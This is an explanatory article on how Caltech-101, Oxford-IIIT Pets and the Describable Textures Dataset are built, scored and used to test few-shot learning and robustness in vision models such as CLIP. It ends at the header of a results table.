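# Caltech-101, Oxford-IIIT Pets and the Describable Textures Dataset as tests of few-shot learning and robustness in vision models

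## What does it mean to call a vision model robust on these datasets?

Caltech-101, Oxford-IIIT Pets and the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD) are public collections of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. Caltech-101 covers about a hundred kinds of everyday object. Oxford-IIIT Pets sorts photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds. DTD sorts surface patterns into 47 classes named by adjectives such as "bubbly" and "dotted".

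All three datasets are small, with fewer than 4,000 training images each in a common split. A large neural network learns little from so few images, so a high score has to come mostly from what it learned elsewhere. Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) measured the benefit of that earlier training in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*. They trained one network design on 1,000 labelled images for each of 19 vision tasks, including these three datasets. Its average accuracy was 42.1% when it started from scratch and 65.6% when it had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs.

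Researchers who report results on these datasets often call a model, or its transfer to new tasks, robust. They use the word for at least five different properties, each of which needs its own test.

### Pretraining and what comes after it

Pretraining means training a model on a large general image collection before using it on a particular task. A pretrained model converts an image into a list of numbers, called its features or embedding, and images that the model treats as alike get similar lists. Using the model on a different task is called transfer.

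A linear probe takes less computation than fine-tuning because it leaves the network's own weights (its internal numerical settings) fixed. The researcher runs the new images through the network and trains only a linear classifier on the resulting features. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. Fine-tuning continues to train the network's own weights on the new images. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared the two methods across 16 networks and 12 datasets. Fine-tuning performed better in 179 of the 192 combinations, and its average advantage was statistically significant on every dataset except Caltech-101.

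Researchers disagree about whether linear probes or fine-tuning makes the better test. Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced the image-and-text model CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They preferred linear probes because fine-tuning can repair poor features and so hide a failure of pretraining. Zhai and colleagues used fine-tuning, and found that linear probes gave lower scores and led to different conclusions. Both positions are defensible, because a probe measures what the features already contain, while fine-tuning measures how good a starting point the weights are. A transfer score therefore means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

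Few-shot use means adapting the model with K labelled images per class, usually 1 to 16. Zero-shot use gives the model only the class names, with no labelled examples from the new dataset. Radford and colleagues ran a human version of this on Pets, in which five people sorted the 3,669 test photographs into breeds with no examples, with one sample photograph of each breed, and with two.

### How CLIP picks a class

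Zero-shot classification needs a model that connects pictures with words, and most later work on these datasets uses CLIP. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into an embedding and one that turns text into an embedding of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained them together on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. Training pulled the embeddings of matching images and texts together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart.

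To classify a photograph, the user writes a short sentence for every class, for instance "A photo of a Siamese, a type of pet." The text network turns the sentence for class i into a vector wᵢ, and the image network turns the photograph into a vector f. The chosen class ŷ is the one whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector:

ŷ = argmaxᵢ cos(wᵢ, f), where cos(wᵢ, f) = (wᵢ · f) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖f‖)

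Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A second formula turns the similarities into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(cos(wᵢ, f) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(wⱼ, f) / τ)

The temperature τ is a number that CLIP learns during training. A smaller τ gives the top-ranked class a larger share of the probability but never changes which class ranks first.

As an invented example, suppose CLIP compares a photograph of a Siamese cat with three breed names and the similarities are 0.29 for Siamese, 0.27 for Birman and 0.24 for Ragdoll. CLIP picks Siamese. At τ = 0.01, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed in training, dividing the similarities by τ gives 29, 27 and 24, which the softmax converts to probabilities of 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. A difference of 0.02 in similarity between Siamese and Birman therefore produces odds of more than seven to one.

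The rule needs no labelled photographs, but someone has to write the sentences it uses. "Boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete, so the prompt for Pets adds "a type of pet". In *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that putting "a" before the class name raised accuracy on Caltech-101 by more than 5%. They also point out that people tune such wordings on a held-out set of labelled images, so a zero-shot score can depend partly on labels.

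### Five properties under one name

Robustness can mean **accuracy across many tasks**. The Siamese photograph stays the same, but the task changes from identifying the breed to naming the kind of object or describing the pattern of the fur. A researcher adapts the model to each dataset and averages its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unaltered test images. Radford and colleagues use this sense when they call CLIP's features more robust to "task shift". Among models with similar ImageNet accuracy, linear probes on CLIP's features scored higher on other datasets than probes on the features of ImageNet-trained models.

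The phrase "robust transfer" is easy to misread here. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared "robust" with standard ImageNet models on 12 datasets, including all three discussed here. "Robust" refers to the models' pretraining, which taught them to resist attacks on ImageNet pictures. The transfer scores are clean accuracy, measured on images that had not been attacked.

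**Accuracy under attack.** An attacker searches for a small change δ to the photograph x that makes the model's error as large as possible:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label, L is the loss (a numerical measure of error), and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the test allows. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the widely used method, projected gradient descent, which changes the picture in repeated steps that raise the loss while keeping the total change within the budget. A person still sees the same Siamese, but CLIP's image vector may have turned far enough for "Birman" to score higher than "Siamese". In the invented example, the two scores start only 0.02 apart. Accuracy on pictures changed in this way is called robust accuracy, and it is meaningful only when reported with ε and the measure of distance used.

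Robustness can mean **accuracy under distribution shift**, where the test images differ from the training images but no adversary chose the difference. For example, a Siamese cat might appear as a pencil sketch, or in rain and bad light. Radford and colleagues, following earlier work by Taori and colleagues, separate natural shifts, where someone collects new pictures, from synthetic ones, where someone alters existing pictures. On seven natural-shift collections, a standard ImageNet network made five times as many mistakes as on ImageNet's validation images. Zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. When the researchers fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly.

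Those seven collections share classes with ImageNet, and the three small datasets are not among them. The survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (Dong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) lists Caltech-101, Pets and DTD as tests of fine-grained classification, and names variants of ImageNet as the usual tests of shift. Radford and colleagues argue, however, that a zero-shot score on a generic benchmark such as CIFAR-10 (small pictures of ten kinds of object) is more a measure of robustness to shift, because the benchmark has a distinct source of pictures but no distinct real-world task. The same argument seems to fit Caltech-101, but it fits Pets less well, since telling breeds apart is a task that people recognise.

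A vision model can be called robust if it still recognizes an object whose texture has changed. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by giving a photographed cat the skin of an elephant while keeping the cat's outline. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network (CNN), gave the original photograph a 71.1% probability of "tabby cat" and the altered one a 63.9% probability of "Indian elephant". The researchers made 1,280 images with conflicting shape and texture. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's.

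This tendency to follow texture when the two cues disagree is called texture bias. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They suppress shape, texture or colour, rather than making cues conflict, and measure how much performance drops each time. On this test, the networks rely mainly on local shape. The two experiments measure different things, so both results can be true. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) found that zero-shot CLIP is biased towards shape, but less so after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

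Whether a model should ignore texture depends on the dataset. Ignoring it helps a model recognize a Siamese cat shown with elephant skin in place of fur. But DTD's labels describe textures, so a model that ignored texture would presumably fail there.

**Rejection of unfamiliar images.** Suppose Siamese is removed from the list of breeds. The correct answer for the photograph is now "none of these", but CLIP's rule always picks a listed class. With similarities of 0.27 for Birman and 0.24 for Ragdoll, and the same temperature, "Birman" gets a probability of 95.3%, which is higher than Siamese got when it was on the list. Recognising such images is called out-of-distribution detection. A detector gives every image a familiarity score, and researchers test how well the score separates images of the known classes from the rest. One common measure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar images accepted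 when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

In this work, Dong and colleagues list Pets among the datasets of known classes and DTD as a typical source of images that clearly differ from those classes. A harder test treats half the breeds in Pets as known and the other half as unknown, which extends the example of the missing Siamese from one breed to many.

"Out-of-distribution" can refer to new classes or new styles of picture, and *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) counts both as distributional shifts. The two require opposite behaviour from a model, which should still answer "Siamese" when shown a sketch of a Siamese cat but should decline to name a breed that is not on its list.

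A high score on one of the five properties does not imply a high score on the others. For example, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP is not robust under synthetic shifts or attacks, and that its good record on natural shifts may come in part from overlap between its training data and the test data. The properties can still be linked. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on repainted pictures, the share of its decisions based on shape rose from 22% to 81%, and it also coped better with almost every image distortion they tried, though not with blurring. But they measured this link for only one network design, and the texture test alone could not have shown it.

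### How the three datasets came to be reported together

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether networks that do better on ImageNet also do better on 12 other datasets, and found that they mostly do. To cover a range of tasks, they included Caltech-101 for general objects, Pets as one of several datasets with closely related classes, and DTD as the only dataset of textures.

The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) of Zhai and colleagues puts all three datasets in its "natural" group. Its other groups contain satellite and medical images and simulated scenes. The rules forbid pretraining on any of the test tasks, even on their images without the labels. Zhai and colleagues write that, ideally, every evaluation would draw a new task. A fixed list is practical, but researchers may gradually fit their methods to it.

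Radford and colleagues began with Kornblith's 12 datasets to avoid suspicion that they had chosen favourable tests. They then argued that this suite leans towards tasks that overlap with ImageNet, and moved to 27 datasets, some of them from VTAB. Their best model's lead over the best earlier one grew from 2.6 to 5 points, so the choice of suite affected the result. Zhou and colleagues selected 11 datasets from CLIP's collection to test CoOp, a method that replaces the hand-written words around a class name with vectors fitted to a few labelled images.

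| Suite | Datasets | Labelled images from the new task | Use of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kornblith and colleagues | 12 | full training sets | linear probe, fine-tuning, training from scratch |
| Zhai and colleagues (VTAB) | 19 | 1,000 per task, or full sets | mainly fine-tuning |
| Radford and colleagues (CLIP) | 12, then 27 | none, a few per class, or full sets | zero-shot, linear probe |
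| Zhou and colleagues (CoOp) | 11 | 1 to 16 per class | learned prompt |

The standard scores in all four suites come from unaltered images. They measure accuracy across tasks, so a researcher who wants to know how a model handles attacks, texture or unfamiliar images needs a separate test.

Researchers still use the few-shot format. In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) compared ways of adapting CLIP on 11 datasets, including Pets and DTD, with the same steps from 1 to 16 images per class. Earlier researchers had concluded that full fine-tuning, which updates all of CLIP's weights, harms the model when there are so few images. Mrabah and colleagues attribute the harm to Adam, a popular training algorithm that rescales each update using statistics from those few images. With plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning beat the lighter methods they tested.

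## What do the three datasets contain, and how are they scored?

Caltech-101, Pets and DTD came from three research projects with different aims, and their creators scored them in three different ways. Later researchers dropped classes, changed the test sets and used different metrics, so the "Caltech-101" scores in two papers may come from different tests.

### Caltech-101

In *Learning Generative Visual Models from Few Training Examples* (2004), Fei-Fei, Fergus and Perona wanted to show that a program could learn an object category from a handful of images. Earlier researchers had mostly tested such programs on one or two categories, and on six at most. To get a larger set, the team picked words from a dictionary that had a drawing beside them, and collected as many pictures as they could for each word from Google's image search. Two graduate students then removed the irrelevant ones, such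 as a zebra-patterned shirt filed under "zebra".

The team also edited the pictures to suit their program, which ordered the parts of an object from left to right. They flipped motorbikes, aeroplanes and cannons so that all faced the same way, and rotated tall objects to an arbitrary angle. *Caltech 101* (Li, Andreetto and Ranzato, 2022), Caltech's own record of the dataset collected in 2003, gives about 40 to 800 images per category, with about 50 in most.

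There was no fixed split between training and test images. For each category, Fei-Fei and colleagues drew 1, 3, 6 or 15 training images at random, then up to 50 test images from the remainder, and repeated the draw ten times. They added 50 assorted "background" images from the internet. The program only had to decide whether each image contained the object.

They measured the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a random picture of the object gets a higher score than a random background picture. Guessing gives 50%. The program averaged 71% after one training image and close to 75% after three. These figures aren't comparable to modern accuracies on Caltech-101, where the model chooses among about a hundred classes and guessing is right about 1% of the time.

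Even this program started with assumptions taken from earlier models of faces, spotted cats and aeroplanes. These three subjects are also among the 101 categories.

### Oxford-IIIT Pets

The classes in collections like Caltech-101 mostly look very different from one another. Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues wanted a test where classes differ only in small details, so in *Cats and Dogs* (2012) they chose 12 cat breeds and 25 dog breeds. They downloaded 2,000 to 2,500 pictures per breed from Catster and Dogster (social networks for pet owners), Flickr groups devoted to single breeds, and Google Images.

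Annotators discarded pictures that were greyscale or badly lit, pictures of pets that were off-centre or wearing clothes, and extra pictures of the same animal. The most common fault was a wrong breed name. Annotators dropped these pictures if they could not correct the name, for instance because the animal was a crossbreed. That left 7,349 images, with up to 200 per breed, and each has an outline of the body and a box around the head.

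Parkhi and colleagues split the Oxford-IIIT Pets images at random into 1,846 for training, 1,834 for validation (choosing settings) and 3,669 for testing. They allow researchers to train on the training and validation images together, 3,680 in total. They score models by mean per-class accuracy.

Their best result on the 37 breeds was 59.21% accuracy, from a program that combined the shape of the animal's face with a histogram of small patches of its fur. That program used the hand-drawn outlines to separate the animal from its background. When it had to find the outline itself, accuracy was 56.68%, which is the fairer baseline for later models. An off-the-shelf program without outlines scored 38.45%, and guessing would score about 3%. Telling cats from dogs was much easier, and face shape alone gave 94.21% accuracy.

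### The Describable Textures Dataset

Most texture datasets before DTD tested whether a program could identify a material or a particular surface. Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013), in *Describing Textures in the Wild*, wanted programs to describe surfaces in ordinary words. The two tasks differ because marble can be veined, stratified and cracked at once, while "veined" also fits a leaf. In *Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation*, Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2015) measured the link between descriptive words and materials on 1,000 pictures of ten materials. Knowing whether one of DTD's words applied reduced the uncertainty about the material by only about 14% on average.

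The team started from 98 texture words that psychologists had identified. They dropped words such as "corrugated", which refers more to the shape of a surface, and "messy", which matches no definite visual feature. They merged near-synonyms such as "coiled", "spiraled" and "corkscrewed", and ended with 47 words, which they call attributes.

Searches on Google and Flickr for these words and related terms returned about 100,000 images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, removed poor pictures and any that were not almost entirely filled by a texture. The remaining pictures could still show recognisable objects. Three workers then voted on whether each picture fitted its word. The researchers checked about 200 highly voted pictures per word by hand and kept 120, giving 5,640 images across the 47 words. A picture's key attribute is the word it was chosen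 to represent.

Any of the other 46 words might also fit the picture. Asking about all of them for every picture would have cost too much, so the team had workers check only 12 pictures per key attribute against every word. This showed which other words occurred with that attribute, and workers answered questions about only those words for the remaining pictures. With about ten questions per picture, this method recovered every attribute for at least 75% of the pictures. For another 20%, it missed one attribute in four on average.

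DTD comes with ten splits, each dividing the images equally into training, validation and test sets. Each test set has 1,880 images, or 40 per class, and the official protocol is to average the results over all ten splits.

The 2013 DTD paper, usually cited in its 2014 conference version, reports mean average precision rather than accuracy. For each of the 47 attributes, a classifier ranked the test images by how strongly they matched the word. Average precision is high when the images that have the attribute come near the top of that ranking, and the reported score is the mean across attributes. The best method reached 61.5%, with a spread of 1.4 points across the ten splits. Results were nearly perfect for "chequered" but much lower for "blotchy" and "smeared".

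### Several right words, one accepted answer

Cimpoi and colleagues defined two tasks on DTD in 2015. In one, called DTD-J, a model must predict every attribute that applies to a picture. In the other, it must predict only the key attribute, and almost every DTD accuracy that researchers now quote is for this second task. If a picture of marble has "veined" as its key attribute, a model that answers "cracked" gets no credit, even when the marble is clearly cracked.

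This rule lowers the highest score that a model can expect. Suppose a model recognises every attribute perfectly but cannot tell which of them the annotators treated as the key one. If mᵢ attributes fit picture i equally well, the model picks the accepted one with probability 1/mᵢ, and its expected accuracy over n pictures is

(1/n) Σᵢ 1/mᵢ

In a hypothetical case, 60% of the pictures fit one word, 30% fit two and 10% fit three. A model that picks at random among the fitting words has an expected accuracy of 0.60 + 0.30/2 + 0.10/3, or 78.3%, even though every word it picks fits the texture.

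The real limit is probably higher than such a calculation suggests, because the voting favoured pictures that illustrate their key word well. It also depends on how the model is used, since a model trained on labelled DTD images can learn which word annotators tend to choose when two apply, which a zero-shot model can't learn from the words alone. Some of the gain from training on DTD may therefore come from learning the annotators' habits rather than from recognising texture better. Estimating the limit directly would require people to take the single-answer test, as five people did for Pets in the CLIP study.

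### Versions with different classes and test images

Pets has changed the least of the three datasets. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (Bang, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) and *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) use data from different sources, but both test on 3,669 pet images, the same number as in the original test set.

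Of the three datasets, Caltech-101 varies most in its number of classes. The downloadable collection has 9,144 images in 102 folders. Ultralytics, a vision software company, says these include a background folder and two folders of human faces, Faces and Faces_easy. The list printed in 2004 has only one "face" category. Keeping every folder gives 102 classes, and dropping the background gives 101. Bang and colleagues follow earlier practice and also drop Faces_easy, which leaves 100.

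Versions of Caltech-101 differ in their test images as well as their classes. Bang and colleagues test on 2,465 images. TensorFlow's *caltech101*, part of a widely used collection of ready-made datasets, keeps all 102 classes and has 6,084 test images and 3,060 training images, which matches 30 per class. Ultralytics notes that Caltech defines no split between training and validation images, and divided the images 80/20 itself.

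These choices affect the score. Li and colleagues used a 102-class version with 6,085 test images and reported zero-shot accuracy about 4 points below the figures for 101 classes. They attribute the gap to the background class, which no written prompt can name because its pictures have nothing in common. That is surely part of the reason, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. A class that the model always gets wrong lowers mean per-class accuracy by at most 1/102, or about one point. A 4-point gap suggests either that they used plain accuracy, in which a large background class counts for more, or that the model also gave the background label to pictures of real objects.

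Before relying on their own data, Li and colleagues checked that CLIP's zero-shot accuracy fell within a rough band of published results: 85 to 92% for Pets, 40 to 50% for DTD, and 80 to 96% for Caltech-101. The Caltech-101 band is so wide that a single score is hard to judge without knowing the version.

DTD has the same 47 classes in every split, but the size of the test set varies. The official splits have 1,880 test images, while the split popularized by CoOp, the prompt-learning method of Zhou and colleagues, has 1,692, or 36 per class. Li and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their absolute scores are not comparable with those from CoOp and the work that followed it. Mixing splits also risks leakage, because all of them divide the same 5,640 images and the training set of one may include test images from another.

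| | Caltech-101 | Pets | DTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total images | 9,144 with background | 7,349 | 5,640 |
| Classes | 100, 101 or 102 | 37 | 47 |
| Images per class | about 40 to 800 | 184 to 200 | 120 |
| Original split | random draws | 1,846 / 1,834 / 3,669 | ten splits of 1,880 / 1,880 / 1,880 |
| First measure | area under ROC curve, object present or absent | mean per-class accuracy | mean average precision |
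| First results | 71% with one training image | 59.21% (56.68% without hand-drawn outlines) | 61.5% |
| Test images in later use | 2,465; 6,084; 6,085 | 3,669 | 1,692; 1,880 |

### Plain and mean per-class accuracy

Plain accuracy, also called top-1 accuracy, is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly. Mean per-class accuracy takes that share for each class separately and then averages over the C classes:

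mean per-class accuracy = (1/C) Σ꜀ (correct images in class c / all images in class c)

The two scores can differ widely when classes differ in size. In a hypothetical test with 200 images of aeroplanes and 10 of anchors, model A is excellent on aeroplanes and poor on anchors, while model B is equally good on both.

| | Aeroplanes correct | Anchors correct | Plain accuracy | Mean per-class accuracy |
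|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 196 of 200 | 5 of 10 | 201/210 = 95.7% | (98% + 50%)/2 = 74% |
| Model B | 180 of 200 | 9 of 10 | 189/210 = 90.0% | (90% + 90%)/2 = 90% |

Model A wins by almost 6 points on plain accuracy and loses by 16 on the other measure.

The 20-to-1 ratio in the example matches the ratio between the largest and smallest classes in Caltech-101. With 30 training images per class, a class of 800 images leaves about 770 for testing, or about an eighth of TensorFlow's test set, while a class of 40 leaves only 10. Plain accuracy on such a test depends heavily on a few large classes.

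The choice between plain accuracy and mean per-class accuracy hardly matters for DTD and Pets. The two measures are identical on DTD, where every class has the same number of test images, and very close on Pets, where each breed has between 88 and 100. Bang and colleagues report plain accuracy on all three datasets, so a reader should not compare their Caltech-101 scores directly with mean per-class figures.

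### How far chance moves a score

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different score. If a model classifies each image correctly with probability p, and the images are independent, the standard error of its accuracy on n images is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of repeated samples would give a score within two standard errors of p. For typical scores on the three datasets, the formula gives:

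| Dataset | Accuracy p | Test images n | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 90% | 3,669 | 0.50 points | ±1.0 |
| Caltech-101 | 94% | 2,465 | 0.48 points | ±0.9 |
| DTD | 50% | 1,692 | 1.22 points | ±2.4 |

The error is largest for DTD because DTD has the fewest test images and p(1 − p) peaks at 50%. Using the official test set of 1,880 images lowers the error only to 1.15 percentage points.

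These figures are for plain accuracy. Mean per-class accuracy is fairer on Caltech-101, where classes differ in size, but it is less stable because a small class's score depends on only a few images. For model B in the invented example, the standard error is 2.1 points for plain accuracy and 4.9 points for mean per-class accuracy, with almost all of the latter due to the ten anchors.

Published error margins often leave out the error that comes from testing on a limited number of images. Bang and colleagues report 94.06 ± 0.08% on Caltech-101 for TDA, a method that adjusts CLIP's answers using a store of its earlier predictions. The 0.08 is the standard deviation over three runs that presented the same 2,465 test images in different orders. The order made little difference, but the error from having only 2,465 images is about six times as large.

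A claimed gain of less than one point needs particular care. If two methods were tested on separate samples of pet images, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √2 × 0.50, or 0.70 points. The gain would have to reach about 1.4 points, or two standard errors, to be distinguishable from chance. On DTD, it would have to reach about 3.4 points.

Researchers nearly always test both methods on the same images, however, and then this calculation is too pessimistic. Images that both methods get right, or both get wrong, have no effect on the difference. Only the disagreements count. If b images are right only under the new method and c only under the old one, the gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

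SE of the gain = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose a new method gets 18 more pet images right than an old one, a gain of 0.49 points. If only the new method is right on b = 28 images and only the old one is right on c = 10, the standard error is 0.17 points. The gain is almost three times that, which is good evidence of a real difference. If b = 118 and c = 100, the gain is still 0.49 points, but the standard error is 0.40 points and chance could easily explain the result. Readers cannot tell which case applies from two published averages. They need each method's answers for each image, or a paired interval calculated by the researchers.

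Some reported gains are too small for any statistical test to show that they are real. Bang and colleagues tried their method, which asks a person to label some of the test images, on BLIP-2, another image-and-text model. Accuracy on Caltech-101 went from 92.58% to 92.60%, and they bolded the second number as the better result. The difference is half an image out of 2,465, averaged over runs. On DTD the gain was 0.17 points, or about three images.

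Li and colleagues compare methods more carefully. In each trial, they give every method the same labelled examples and test images, then analyse the differences. To check whether an average gain over their ten datasets would survive a different choice of datasets, they recalculate the average 10,000 times, each time drawing ten datasets at random from the original ten with repeats allowed. One method's lead of 1.92 points had a 95% interval from 0.87 to 2.98. Treating their 4,800 results as independent would have been wrong, because all results on one dataset share its test images, and would have made the intervals roughly ten times narrower.

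None of these intervals accounts for faults in the images or labels. A larger sample collected in the same way would have the same faults.

### Wrong and overlapping labels

No one appears to have published an audit of label errors or duplicate images in Caltech-101, Pets or DTD. Northcutt and colleagues' audit of test sets includes Caltech-256, but that is a larger, separate collection, and its error rate should not be applied to Caltech-101. Without an audit, the best evidence of label accuracy is how the datasets' makers checked their labels.

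Pets had the most direct check, since annotators looked for wrong breed names and repeated pictures of the same animal. But Parkhi and colleagues' description of the collection does not estimate how many errors remained. DTD's makers collected five answers to each question about additional attributes and used a statistical model to give unreliable workers less weight. They found that about 0.5% of workers had labelled images at random. This method guards against careless answers, but it cannot settle whether a surface is "blotchy" or "smeared" when both words fit.

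For Caltech-101, the two students mainly removed irrelevant pictures, but some classes overlap, such as "chair" and "windsor-chair", "crocodile" and "crocodile-head", and "lotus" and "waterlilly". A model that labels a Windsor chair "chair" is therefore correct but still marked wrong. The downloadable version also has two overlapping face folders, one of which the 100-class version drops.

Wrong labels matter more as scores approach 100%. Bang and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of 95.86% on Caltech-101 with SigLIP, a newer model similar to CLIP, which leaves about 102 mistakes among 2,465 images. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the labels, or about 25, were wrong. If SigLIP named the true class for all of those images, about a quarter of its recorded mistakes would be errors in the dataset, and another model could score higher by reproducing the wrong labels. On DTD, where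 models still miss many more images, the same error rate would matter much less than the rule that only one word counts as correct.

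## How are few-shot scores on these datasets produced?

Few-shot testing is as old as Caltech-101, but in the first test on that dataset, a model only had to decide whether a picture contained a particular object. In later tests, it had to choose between classes. In an episodic test, researchers draw a few classes at random, often five, give the model one or five labelled images of each, and have it sort new images into those classes. They repeat this over many draws and average the accuracy.

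Most work on CLIP uses a harder test, in which the model chooses among all the classes of a dataset at once. Guessing is right 20% of the time with five classes, but only about 3% with 37 breeds and 2% with 47 textures. Good models also lose accuracy as the number of classes grows. Suppose a model ranks the right texture above any one wrong texture 98% of the time, and that these comparisons are independent. It is then right 0.98⁴ = 92% of the time with five classes, but only 0.98⁴⁶ = 39% with all 47. An episodic score is therefore a poor guide to a model's accuracy on the full list.

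### The CoOp protocol

The usual procedure comes from Zhou and colleagues' work on CoOp, and later researchers have kept most of it:

1. The researcher draws K training images at random from each class, with K = 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. These images form the support set. At K = 16 it holds 592 images for Pets and 752 for DTD.
2. The researcher repeats the draw with several random seeds, often three, because a single draw may contain unusually clear or unusually odd pictures.
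3. The researcher chooses the prompt that will surround each class name, or a starting point from which to learn one.
4. The method adapts CLIP using the support set.
5. The researcher tests the adapted model on the full test set, with every class as a possible answer, and averages over the seeds.

CoOp learns its prompt in step 4. Tonoy, Ghiasvand and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases*, describe the standard version. CoOp places 16 vectors of 512 numbers before the class name and uses the same 16 for every class. The vectors start at random values. CoOp then adjusts them to lower the cross-entropy loss over the n images in the support set:

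L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that CLIP gives to the correct class of image xᵢ. CLIP's own two networks stay fixed.

The prompt is a 16 × 512 table, so 8,192 numbers must be fitted, from only 37 photographs in the one-shot test on Pets. Tonoy and colleagues wrote this table as the product of a 16 × 4 table and a 4 × 512 table, which cuts the count to 2,112. With one image per class, the smaller prompt raised average accuracy over seven datasets from 68.2% to 70.1%. With 16 images per class, the two prompts scored within half a point of each other.

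### Testing on held-out classes and on other datasets

A learned prompt can take any class name, including names not used in training, whereas an ordinary linear probe has no output for a class without examples. Researchers use this flexibility in two extensions of the protocol.

In the held-out test, they usually split a dataset's classes in half, learn the prompt on one half, and measure accuracy on the seen classes (S) and the unseen classes (U) separately. They combine the two with the harmonic mean:

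H = 2SU / (S + U)

A model that scores 80% on seen classes and 60% on unseen ones has a harmonic mean of 2 × 80 × 60 / (80 + 60) = 68.6%, slightly below the ordinary average of 70%. The gap grows as the two scores become more unequal. A model with 95% and 45% has the same ordinary average, but its harmonic mean is only 61.1%.

CoOp does poorly on this test, and more examples make it worse on unseen classes. In Tonoy and colleagues' experiments, going from 1 to 16 images per class raised CoOp's average accuracy on seen classes from 73.0% to 83.6% but lowered it on unseen classes from 67.2% to 63.3%. The vectors had presumably fit the training classes rather than the general task. The smaller prompt reduced this problem, with 65.8% accuracy on unseen classes at 16 images.

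Scores on unseen classes can look surprisingly high because the model normally chooses only among those classes. On Pets, it chooses among about 18 breeds instead of 37. CoOp's 92.7% on unseen breeds, after training on four images of each seen breed, is therefore not comparable to accuracy over the whole dataset.

The other extension trains the prompt on ImageNet, typically with 16 images for each of its 1,000 classes, and then uses the same vectors with the class names of Caltech-101, Pets and DTD. The model gets no labelled images from these three datasets. A good score shows that the prompt works on datasets it wasn't trained on, though not necessarily on new classes. ImageNet includes many dog breeds and everyday objects, so DTD's texture classes differ more from the training classes than those of Pets and Caltech-101 do.

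### How the main kinds of method use the examples

**Linear probes** fit one weight vector per class to the image features. With the 512-number feature vectors of CLIP's ViT-B/16 version, a probe for Pets has 18,944 weights. A plain probe learns all of them from the support set, without using what CLIP's text network has learned about the breed names. Newer probes use that information. CLAP, which Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps each class's weights close to the text vector for its name, which limits how far a few unusual images can shift them. LP++, from the same year, computes its learning rates (the numbers that scale each training step) from the data, so it doesn't need to search for them.

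**Learned prompts**, as in CoOp, change the text vectors instead. They have few parameters to train, but each training step requires backpropagation through the text network. Mrabah and colleagues timed several methods on SUN397, a dataset of 397 scene types, with 16 images per class. CoOp took 78 minutes and LP++ took two, partly because CoOp's training schedule was long.

**Stored examples** can work without any training. Tip-Adapter, the best-known method of this kind, keeps the features x₁, x₂, … of the labelled images and compares each test image f with them. Class c gets the score

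score(c) = text score(c) + α Σⱼ exp(−β(1 − cos(f, xⱼ)))

where the sum covers the stored images of class c. The number α sets how much the stored images count against the class name, and β sets how quickly an image's influence fades as it becomes less similar. For example, at β = 5 a stored photograph with similarity 0.9 adds 0.61 to the sum and one with similarity 0.6 adds 0.14. At β = 20 the first adds 0.14 and the second almost nothing.

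A simpler relative of this method averages the labelled images of each class into one vector μ, and mixes it with the text vector t:

p = λμ + (1 − λ)t

This is zero-shot CLIP at λ = 0 and a nearest-class-mean classifier at λ = 1. The nearest-class-mean classifier does not use the class names and assigns each test image to the class whose average is most similar to it.

**Weight updates** change CLIP's networks themselves. In the version that Mrabah and colleagues analysed, full fine-tuning adjusts 122.7 million weights in the main layers. LoRA, a low-rank method, freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to W. At rank 2, it trains about 0.5 million numbers. This saves memory but hardly any time, because training still has to pass errors back through the whole network. On SUN397, LoRA took 19 minutes and full fine-tuning took 20.

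### Scores on the three datasets

Li and colleagues ran many of these methods on the same support sets. The table gives the methods' accuracies with CLIP ViT-B/16 and 16 images per class, averaged over five draws. For Caltech-101, they used the 102-class version, which includes a background class that lowers the zero-shot score.

| Method | Caltech-101 | Pets | DTD |
|---|---|---|---|
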